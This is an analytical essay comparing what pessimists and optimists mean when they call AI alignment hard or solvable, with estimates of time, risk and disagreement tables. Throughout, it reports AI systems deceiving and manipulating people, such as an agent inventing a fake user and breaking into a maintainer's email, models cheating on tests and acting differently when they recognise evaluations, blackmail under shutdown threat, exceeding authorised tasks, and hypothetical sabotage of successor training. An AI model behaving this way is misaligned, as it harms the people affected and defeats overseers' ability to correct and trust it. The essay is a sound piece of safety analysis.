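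Enhancement also takes time. Suppose ordinary researchers would need 60 years to reach an acceptable chance of success on one try, and enhanced researchers would need ten, but enhancing people would first take 25. A society with 40 years could reach that chance only through enhancement, which would take 35 years in total. A society with 20 years could not reach it either way. Anyone who holds the enhancement view therefore has a strong reason to want a long halt, even if the alignment research would be fairly quick.

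The enhancement plan resembles Carlsmith's, in which people first build a trustworthy AI assistant and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. An enhanced person starts with human motives, which is an advantage over an AI system whose goals are unknown. But people can copy an AI system, test it thousands of times and restrict what it does in ways that nobody would accept for a person. Very large changes to a human mind might also alter its motives. If so, enhancement would recreate a version of the problem it was meant to solve.

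The evidence that ordinary people are not good enough to solve alignment is thin. In a comment on the strategy update, one reader guesses that only 10 to 20 people have ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them share the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to absolute rest, and then special relativity arrived quite suddenly. The commenter thinks that researchers could solve technical alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. The physics example shows why past failure by a few like-minded people is weak evidence about the limits of human ability. It doesn't show that alignment will go the same way, because great discoveries are easier to remember than long failures.

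### Only as hard as the steam engine

Michael Dickens argues that people would probably die even if alignment were near the easy end of Olah's scale. He was answering Hubinger, who had said that alignment would be no harder than the steam engine if researchers only needed to train away easily detectable bad behaviour. Hubinger expected humanity to manage that. Dickens thinks humanity would fail unless governments and AI developers start taking extinction more seriously.

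Thomas Savery invented the first commercial steam pump in 1698, but it had various problems and he eventually gave up on improving it. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes and, according to one story, drove it into a wall. Dickens asks the reader to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, having never heard of brakes, when any mistake in the design is fatal.

He then describes two ways to fail. In one, a developer aligns a model that is nearly powerful enough to kill everyone, then scales it up. The old techniques stop working, and a little tinkering would fix them, but the new model passes the tests that caught its predecessor and escapes before anyone can make the changes. In the other, the leading developer knows how to align a superintelligence but doesn't take the time, either because a competitor is close behind or because its chief executive wants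 power.

The first story is mainly technical, because whether a technique that works on a weaker model also works on a stronger one depends on the models. Institutions still have some influence, since a patient developer could scale up in smaller steps and narrow the gap between the last model it tested and the next. The second story is institutional, because the knowledge exists but the developer doesn't use it. A treaty that removed the need to hurry would prevent many failures of the second kind but only some of the first. With unlimited retries, even a careless developer could recover from both kinds by repairing the damage afterwards.

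Only the second story answers Hubinger while keeping to his easy case, in which the bad behaviour is easy to detect. Dickens's story about a superintelligence that fakes good behaviour during its tests changes the problem as well as the conditions for solving it.

The comparison with steam engines also means something different without retries. Alignment researchers may already have done about as much work as steam engine safety took. But engineers did that work over two centuries, improving boilers after earlier ones burst. Building a steam engine that must work the first time is harder, so Dickens and Hubinger could agree about the amount of work and disagree about the risk.

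Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at 10% if alignment is easy and the techniques carry over. Let *g* be the probability that they do carry over, given that alignment is easy, and *u* the chance of extinction if they don't. Then

*P*(extinction, if alignment is easy) = 0.1*g* + *u*(1 − *g*).

If *u* is 80%, the result is above one half whenever *g* is below about 43%. If *u* is 60%, *g* has to be below 20%. The conclusion that people would probably die therefore depends on both values. Dickens gives no figure for either, though he calls it unlikely that techniques will carry over, because nobody can predict the properties of a mind that can out-think them.

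Hubinger is less optimistic overall than this exchange suggests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he (writing as evhub, 2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones, partly because people will have to oversee systems smarter than themselves. He assigns substantial probability to the harder levels of Olah's scale.

### A decade of delay

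*AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, describes what its six authors think governments should do. Under their proposal, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, one of the six, contrasts "maybe a decade or so" of development with a single year.

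Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the authors and a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that a few months are too few to solve alignment and that it will probably take more than a year (interview by Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). If only humans did the research, he thinks even a decade would probably not be enough. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers working at 100 times human speed would finish in a few years.

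*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the plan's stages. Developers first build strong controls, with independently trained AI systems watching one another and teams attacking the defences to test them. They use better data, redesigned training and tools for inspecting models to make AI systems that match top human experts and are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every situation. They then set vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment, hoping to develop AI that people can reliably understand or even prove safe.

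A billion researchers at 100 times human speed would do 100 billion researcher-years of work in each calendar year. The forum post that compared alignment with steam engines and rockets implied a total of at most 270,000 person-years, which they would complete in under a minute and a half. Kokotajlo still expects this workforce to need years. He may think the problem is much larger, but his reasons are mostly about steps that must happen in sequence. Developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some training runs with a different design. Misaligned systems may also hide their faults until it is too late, so researchers can't rely on trial and error.

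The plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but the deal might not last that long. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains why in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The planners expect inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and calculate that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Arms control agreements often collapse, and better chips and algorithms will eventually make dangerous AI too cheap to police. Alexander concludes that the signatories should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

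In the notation of the 2021 argument, Plan A is meant to raise the lead time *L* to a decade or more and use AI labour to bring the time needed, *T*, below it. It could fail if the deal collapsed early or the AI researchers proved untrustworthy. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow the plan, though some of that risk may not come from alignment, which is only one of the problems the plan addresses. He and his colleagues put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%, and he doesn't expect people to solve alignment in time.

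### Christiano's three years

In Toronto in November 2026, Christiano gave even odds of a takeover given three years of development at full speed. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Christiano puts the risk of takeover in the next year significantly above 10% if development proceeds at full speed. If a takeover required superintelligence, dividing by the 33% chance that superintelligence arrives would put the risk given its arrival significantly above 30%. The figure would be lower if a weaker system could also take over. Either way, it is the chance that alignment fails for developers who hurry, and Christiano doesn't give one for developers who take ten years.

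Christiano's technical worry is about what training rewards. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Hinton regard training on human ratings as a temporary fix, because it teaches a model to score well rather than to help. Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent that posted malicious code to complete a challenge during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the software's human maintainer stood in its way, the agent invented a second user to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said AI systems can recognize tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. A company that tested for twice as long might therefore not learn twice as much.

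Security is the only remedy for which Christiano gives a length of time. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, because thieves could take the results, and he told Patel that repairing security would take months, possibly six to 12. Those repairs would protect the leader's ability to delay, but the figure is not an estimate of how long alignment takes. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find the solution while AI is rapidly improving itself. Several approaches with less than even odds could still give a good chance together, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason and people can tell which one has worked.

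Christiano used to be more hopeful. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. According to Constantin, the developments that changed his view include hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is close to the one he might have described in 2016. His new pessimism thus seems to come much more from having less time than from learning that the problem itself is harder.

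### Whether the meaning of "hard" shifts

Critics could accuse pessimists of using "hard" in two senses. Pessimists describe obstacles to alignment that sound permanent, but when someone objects that nothing is impossible, they reply that they only meant it can't be solved in time.

| Source | System and standard | Inputs assumed | Chance of success | Left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* | AGI able to stop all rivals; someone survives | Present techniques, about two years, one try | Close to zero | The chance with decades and one try |
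| Bensinger and colleagues | Superintelligence; humanity survives | Present understanding and methods | Low, no figure | How fast understanding can improve |
| MIRI | Smarter-than-human AI; humanity survives | The field of 2023, about nine years | "Very unlikely" | The chance after a long halt |
| Dickens | Superintelligence; humanity survives | An easy problem, one try, incautious developers | Below half | Whether techniques carry over, as a figure |
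| Rodriguez and Cox (Kokotajlo) | Superintelligence; no total catastrophe | About a decade, a billion fast AI researchers | About 85% | How much of the other 15% is misalignment |
| Wells (Christiano) | Any AI able to take over; no takeover | Three years at full speed | About half | How much time would be enough |

None of these claims is absolute, since each would leave room for success with enough time, ability or retries. The charge therefore has to rest on how pessimists argue, and the best evidence for it is in the middle of *AGI Ruin*.

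In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky describes two approaches to alignment. One is to build an AI that wants what humanity would want after ideal reflection. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down even though it doesn't share their values exactly. He calls both "unsolvable for two different sets of reasons". He compares training a general reasoner to accept correction to training a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer that 222 + 222 = 555. He also writes that intelligence has a relatively simple core and that alignment has none. Yet the document begins by saying that none of the difficulties it describes is impossible to overcome, and it imagines a textbook of simple ideas that work.

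Some of the conflict disappears on a closer reading. The claim that alignment has no simple core is about what training finds by itself. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing corrects a wrong goal as long as the system behaves well in training. An engineer could still know a simple method that training would never find. Yudkowsky also calls the first approach unworkable only on the first try. He sets no such limit when he discusses corrigibility and reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let itself be shut down. Someone who read only that passage could reasonably conclude that he thinks no amount of effort would be enough, although the disclaimer at the start of his list applies to that passage too.

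The pessimists' best defence is that their permanent-sounding claims are reasons for their conclusion about time. If training doesn't correct wrong goals, that is true in every society and helps explain why *T* is long. A short *L* then makes failure likely. An argument can use both kinds of claim without confusing them, just as a doctor can say that a disease resists every known drug and that the patient has six months to live.

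This works only if the argument includes some estimate of *T*. *AGI Ruin* offers dozens of reasons to think that alignment takes a long time, but they don't show whether it would take 15 years or 60. That may not have mattered to Yudkowsky in 2022. He expected a deadline of a couple of years and thought any plausible amount of effort would fall short, so specifying the amount would not have changed his conclusion.

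This ambiguity does more harm now that pessimists are asking for much more time. If governments are considering a 20-year halt, "alignment is hard" could be a reason to agree to it, because two years would be too few, or a reason to expect it to fail. One commenter on MIRI's update avoids the ambiguity by relying on the premise that researchers won't solve alignment in time. The commenter says they would be much less eager for government intervention without that premise. It is about what happens if researchers don't get more time, so it can support asking for more.

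Another commenter worries about MIRI's reputation if alignment research appears to make progress. People can maintain that the problem is too hard to solve in time despite any amount of progress, as long as the deadline also moves closer. Christiano's estimate shows that this can be a sensible change of mind, but an outsider can check it only if the forecaster says how much of the change came from the deadline.

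The missing figures also hide a disagreement among the pessimists. Kokotajlo, Soares and Yudkowsky all say that people are not on course to solve alignment in time, but they disagree about what to do with ten extra years. Kokotajlo would spend them getting AI systems to do the research, and thinks the systems would probably succeed if governments carried out Plan A really well. Soares and Yudkowsky don't think people at their present level of ability should attempt alignment at all, so they presumably wouldn't trust people to decide when a billion AI researchers had finished.

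## What optimists mean when they call alignment easy or solvable

Optimists also don't say how much effort they are assuming, so two of them can give nearly the same estimate of the risk and still disagree about how much work remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports two such estimates. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5% to 8%, even without further progress on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks the existential risk from misalignment could come down to 7% if governments had the political will to coordinate and people invested heavily in safety.

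Dalrymple's response curve is already high, and it is nearly flat because more research could add only a few percentage points. Greenblatt, who calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try", has a steep one. A government that halved its alignment budget might do little harm if Dalrymple is right and a great deal if Greenblatt is.

### Little further work needed

Until January 2026, Dalrymple's estimate was 40% to 50%. He finds current models better aligned than he expected, which makes him hopeful that people can use weaker, trusted models to oversee stronger ones.

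Lowering the probability of extinction from 40% to 8% divides the odds by almost 8, and lowering it from 50% to 5% divides them by 19. By Bayes' rule, evidence can justify such a change only if it is 8 to 19 times as likely in a world where humanity survives AI as in a world where it doesn't. The good behaviour of current models is evidence that strong only if a world where humanity doesn't survive would probably have produced badly behaved models by now. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only in very capable systems. He would therefore expect fairly well-behaved models in both worlds, so their good behaviour should hardly change his estimate.

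Even with "no further progress", companies would still have to put effort into applying existing methods to every new model, testing the results and holding back the models that failed. Dalrymple's estimate presumably relies on a forecast that they will do so.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another researcher, quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he says he is fairly but not fully convinced that current tools will probably be enough.

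Part of his evidence comes from an experiment by Apollo Research, in which a model acted as a trader at an imaginary firm. It made an illegal trade after colleagues pressured it and let slip news of a merger. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model guessed that its managers wanted the trade but would rather not say so. Such behaviour almost disappeared when the instructions strongly discouraged it. Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity. The share of lies fell from 25% to 5%, and the model did not learn to fool the detector, even though the researchers never updated the detector during training.

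His other main argument, made in reply to Hubinger's November 2025 post on why alignment remains hard, is that alignment is easier than people expected "because we can fail at it many times and still be OK" (quoted in Transformer). He thinks no new model will suddenly become able to overpower everyone, since new models need a lot of capital, improve slowly during training and have so far been only a little better than the ones before.

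The number of retries a society gets helps determine whether it succeeds at alignment. Garriga-Alonso expects many retries mainly because he thinks capabilities will grow smoothly, which has little to do with institutions. Yudkowsky expects only one critical try. Their disagreement is about the technology, so a treaty would not settle it.

Hubinger answered that people could lose the chance to retry alignment before any model can take over. Developers will probably use each model to help design the next one. A misaligned model could sabotage that research so that its successor shared its goals instead of the developers', and leave the takeover to a later model.

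The value of a retry therefore depends on whether people notice the failure. Suppose each new model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and developers catch and repair the fault in 95% of those cases. One model in 100 slips through, and the chance that at least one slips through in ten generations is about 10%. If models learn to hide their faults so well that developers catch only half, that chance rises to 65%.

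Garriga-Alonso expected developers to catch any models that were plotting, partly because models were not smart enough to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and nobody had seen a model plan a takeover there. This evidence has become weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute found that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning and can better control what they do write.

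In his exchange with Hubinger, Garriga-Alonso conceded that the world would be in terrible shape if every alignment researcher quit, and said that the current level of investment seemed to be working. So his "by default" describes a world in which companies keep paying for roughly as much alignment research as they do now. In a profile for MATS, a training programme for researchers, he limits the claim further. He considers alignment solved for models "in the current paradigm" and lists the risk from future models among the problems that remain.

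### *AI is easy to control*, three years later

The best-known earlier case for optimism is *AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. They put the risk of AI takeover at about 1%. They argued mainly that developers can read and adjust every weight in a neural network, whereas parents and governments have to influence human brains from outside. Training uses this access to change whatever in the network contributes to bad behaviour.

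Some later developments support them. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether anyone could get an AI system to understand human values. Systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing millions of games against itself, did not show how to do it. Language models have since picked up much of that understanding from human writing. The lie-detector experiment also shows how developers can use a model's internal activity to change its behaviour.

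But access to the weights has not made models easy to understand. In the AuditBench experiments, tools that examined a model's internal workings often helped the investigator less than well-chosen questions did. After OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets in July 2026, the company concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

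Belrose and Pope could reply that OpenAI had the means to control its agents but used those means badly. A pessimist could reply that what matters is whether companies will control AI while building it as fast as they do. "Easy to control" doesn't specify how careful the developer is, so both replies are consistent with the incident.

### Solvable if people do the work

Someone can call alignment solvable and still expect disaster. In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that the problem was solvable and that nobody was on track to solve it. He counted about 300 alignment researchers against at least 100,000 people working on machine learning. OpenAI, a company of 400, had about seven people on its team for overseeing superhuman systems.

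Aschenbrenner regarded the lack of progress as almost no evidence that alignment was hard, because the effort made so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4 either. He wanted something like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped produce Covid vaccines within a year. He also expected society to start taking the problem seriously, as it had with Covid in early 2020, when the United States went from dismissing the virus to locking down within weeks. His optimism was therefore partly a forecast about how institutions would respond. By 2025 the number of technical researchers had doubled to about 600, still far short of the effort he wanted.

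A few months after Aschenbrenner's essay, OpenAI announced a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that would try to align superintelligent AI within four years. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the plan, which was to build a trustworthy AI researcher of human ability and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, so nobody found out whether four years would have been enough.

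Leike now leads a similar team at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that he has never been so optimistic about alignment. Early in 2025 he was nervous because more reinforcement learning seemed to be making models behave worse. OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests. By the end of the year, newer models were behaving much better.

Anthropic measures misaligned behavior with automated audits. One AI system puts the model in a tempting situation, for example by threatening to shut it down unless it harms someone, and another judges the model's response. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. Leike says simple remedies, mainly new training data, reduced harmful independent actions such as blackmail to essentially zero.

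A model that recognizes an audit might behave well only because it is being audited. Leike's team found that one dataset had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to suspect a test. After they removed it, the finished model suspected tests less and behaved better, which is some evidence that the improvement was real. Leike calls audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

Leike does not think anyone has solved alignment for superintelligence. People can still read and understand what today's models produce, which he describes as working "on easy mode". His team spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard tasks with no clear right answer, but made little progress and did not really know why.

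Leike is optimistic because he chooses an easier target. He wants a model that is as good at alignment research as his own team and that the team trusts more than itself to do it well. If people can work out how to align a superintelligence, he argues, so can an AI researcher of human ability. This shows that the model could succeed eventually, but not that it would finish in the time society has. Leike accepts that time may run short, because automating research also brings superintelligence sooner. For him, "solvable" means that the response curve reaches a high level somewhere, and he warns that people have to do the work to get there.

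The computer scientist Stuart Russell also thinks safe AI is possible, but he doesn't expect companies to build it without regulation. He thinks they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroids. That standard is far stricter than the one behind most optimistic estimates. A 5% risk of extinction, though ten times lower than 50%, would still be far too high for a power station.

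Progress can also be real but too slow. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an article on the blog Windows on Theory, reports that more capable models have also become more aligned by several measures, but not by enough to keep up with the higher stakes. Suppose that each year models make half as many serious mistakes, but each mistake does three times as much damage. The expected damage then grows by half every year. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore be describing the same models, with the optimist citing the drop in mistakes and the pessimist citing the rise in damage.

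### "Up to that challenge"

Hubinger is harder to classify. On Olah's scale of difficulty, he expects success if alignment is as hard as the steam engine, but he thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo program. Under the username evhub, he writes of the easier case that "we're very much up to that challenge".

This claim is about people as well as machines. In the easier case, developers can detect every kind of bad behaviour that matters and train it away. To succeed, they have to look for the behaviour, spend time removing it, and hold a model back when they can't. Hubinger says he doesn't expect them to fail, so he must think they will be willing to do this as well as able. He adds that failure would be particularly embarrassing, which suggests he thinks they could avoid it.

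It is also unclear who "we" refers to. Hubinger first wrote the document for colleagues at Anthropic, and a careful company's confidence in itself may be justified. But humanity needs every developer of sufficiently powerful AI to succeed. If there are five such developers and each has an independent 98% chance of solving the easy case, the chance that all five solve it is about 90%.

For the harder case, Hubinger describes three ways a model might develop bad goals. He gave odds for each in early 2024 and discussed them again in November 2025.

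| Source of the bad goals | Chance of catastrophe, 2024 | View in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5% |
| Further training that favours a misaligned character the model can imitate | 10–15% | Seen so far only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and barely tested |

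The last row worries him most because an agent that runs a business for years does better if it gathers resources and influence. A capable agent with its own long-term goals might then pretend to be aligned so that its developers don't change those goals. Developers had done little training on such long tasks by late 2025, so he thought the good behaviour of existing models was little evidence about this risk.

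If the three dangers were independent, and the second and third kept their old odds, the chance of catastrophe from at least one of them would be between 29% and 39%. Hubinger doesn't combine them, and a remedy for one might help with another. He also doesn't say how much research he is assuming. A 25% chance of catastrophe could mean that the problem is probably mild regardless of how much effort researchers make, or that it is severe and they will probably make enough effort to fix it.

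He writes that handing the hard problems to AI researchers might take a while, and that developers might not have the time "if we're locked in a race". His easier case also depends on time, because a company in a race could skip the tests that reveal detectable faults. The label "Apollo" is also incomplete as a warning. The Apollo programme met its deadline of under nine years because the United States was willing to pay for it.

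### How much time developers offer

Companies' decisions are also evidence of what optimists believe. A developer that proposes to wait only ten weeks presumably does not think alignment needs ten more years.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that people can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices. Transformer reports that he has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. If he holds both views, he must think that much of the risk comes from choices that people may get wrong, though the 25% may include dangers other than misalignment. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the position as a belief in operational excellence and moderate caution. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for what comes next.

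Amodei proposes a law that would make developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic will meanwhile try a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial".

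Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

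Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Even then, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

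Amodei designed the wait of 60 to 90 days to stop AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding, and he offers it as a starting point that might pass Congress. It is not his estimate of how long alignment takes. In September, he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's estimate, the legal wait would provide between a twelfth and a sixth of that time. Amodei's other proposals might provide more.

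The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days probably reflects competition more than difficulty. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law would slow them all down. Amodei argued in September that coordination would give developers time without losing their commercial advantage. So 14 days is roughly what Anthropic will provide alone for now, and it would accept the longer wait if others had to do the same.

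Amodei also thinks the value of extra time depends on when people get it. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that matters. He compares studying them to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a response curve that counts only years is misleading, because a year with the models of 2026 could be more useful than a year with those of 2023.

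He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Stopping would be a strong response to the hardest version of the problem, but only if Anthropic recognized that version in time and its rivals stopped too.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided over alignment concerns not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the previous model on a test of staying within its authorized tasks and a test of reporting truthfully what it had done.

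Hubinger expects developers to succeed in cases like this one, where the company detected the fault and kept the model off the market. The decision also shows that alignment can get worse from one version to the next, despite the steady improvement that Leike described in 2025. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, explains that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorized behaviour. Customers find persistence useful, so developers will continue to face pressure to train for it.

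The decision provides little evidence about how long alignment takes. OpenAI withheld a product but kept developing AI, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That short gap could mean that the faults were easy to fix, that the company fixed only what its tests could measure, or that it already had a better model in training. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies were under pressure to look responsible. Outsiders also learn only about the faults that a company catches, so they would not hear of a model that deceived its testers.

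OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (November 30, 2026), also proposes changing the task by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers who kept to such a limit might succeed with less alignment research, because they would have a weaker system to align.

### Optimists and pessimists in common form

The table gives each claim's target and standard of safety, the inputs it assumes and the chance of success. The last three rows are pessimistic claims.

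| Source | Target and standard | Inputs assumed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Dalrymple) | Future AI; no human extinction | No further alignment progress | 92–95% |
| *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* | AI of the current kind; it does what developers intend | Today's tools and investment, many retries | "Probably", no figure |
| *Alignment is not solved* | A trusted AI researcher of human ability, then superintelligence | Continued work, time unspecified | "Looks solvable", no figure |
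| Transformer (Greenblatt) | Future AI; no existential catastrophe from misalignment | International coordination and heavy investment | 93% |
| evhub | Models whose faults people can detect | A competent effort by "us" | High, no figure |
| Amodei | Powerful AI; "very small" risk | The right choices, a slower pace, no pause | High, no figure |
| Lifland | Superintelligence; very small risk | A year or two, with help from AI | Too low for confidence |
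| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence; no total catastrophe | About a decade, a billion fast AI researchers | About 85% |
| Yudkowsky | AGI able to stop all rivals; someone survives | About two years, one try | Close to zero |

To find out what two people disagree about, one can ask each to estimate the chance of success given the same system, standard and inputs. If their estimates differ, they disagree about the response curve, which relates inputs to the chance of success. If their estimates match but they still predict different outcomes, they expect society to provide different inputs. If they agree on both the estimates and the expected inputs, but one calls alignment "hard" and the other "solvable", they disagree only about which word to use.

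Amodei and Lifland both want developers to slow down, and Lifland welcomes the waiting period. But they disagree about how much time alignment research needs. Lifland doesn't think a year or two is enough to learn with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help, and therefore wants a pause and an agreement with China.

Hubinger and Dickens come closer to disagreeing about inputs. If alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine, Hubinger expects developers to do what is necessary, while Dickens thinks they may be too hurried to do so.

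Hubinger and Leike work at the same company and seem to differ mostly in emphasis. Hubinger calls alignment "a hard, unsolved problem", while Leike thinks it "increasingly looks solvable". They agree that current models are fairly well aligned, that nobody knows how to oversee systems much smarter than people, and that AI should do much of the remaining research. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo may also be closer than their reputations suggest. For a world that tries very hard, Greenblatt puts the risk at 7% and Kokotajlo puts it at 15%, but Kokotajlo's figure covers catastrophes of every kind.

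| People compared | Where they differ | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple and Yudkowsky | What today's methods would achieve with superhuman AI | Response curve |
| Amodei and Lifland | How much an extra year or two would reduce the risk | Response curve |
| Garriga-Alonso and Yudkowsky | How many failures people could survive | Provided inputs, though technology sets this one more than institutions do |
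| Hubinger and Dickens | Whether developers would take enough care with an easy problem | Mainly provided inputs |
| Greenblatt and Kokotajlo | 7% or 15% risk after a very large effort, with different catastrophes counted | Mostly the word "hard", perhaps also the response curve |
| Hubinger and Leike | Whether to stress the unsolved part or the progress | Mostly the word "hard" |
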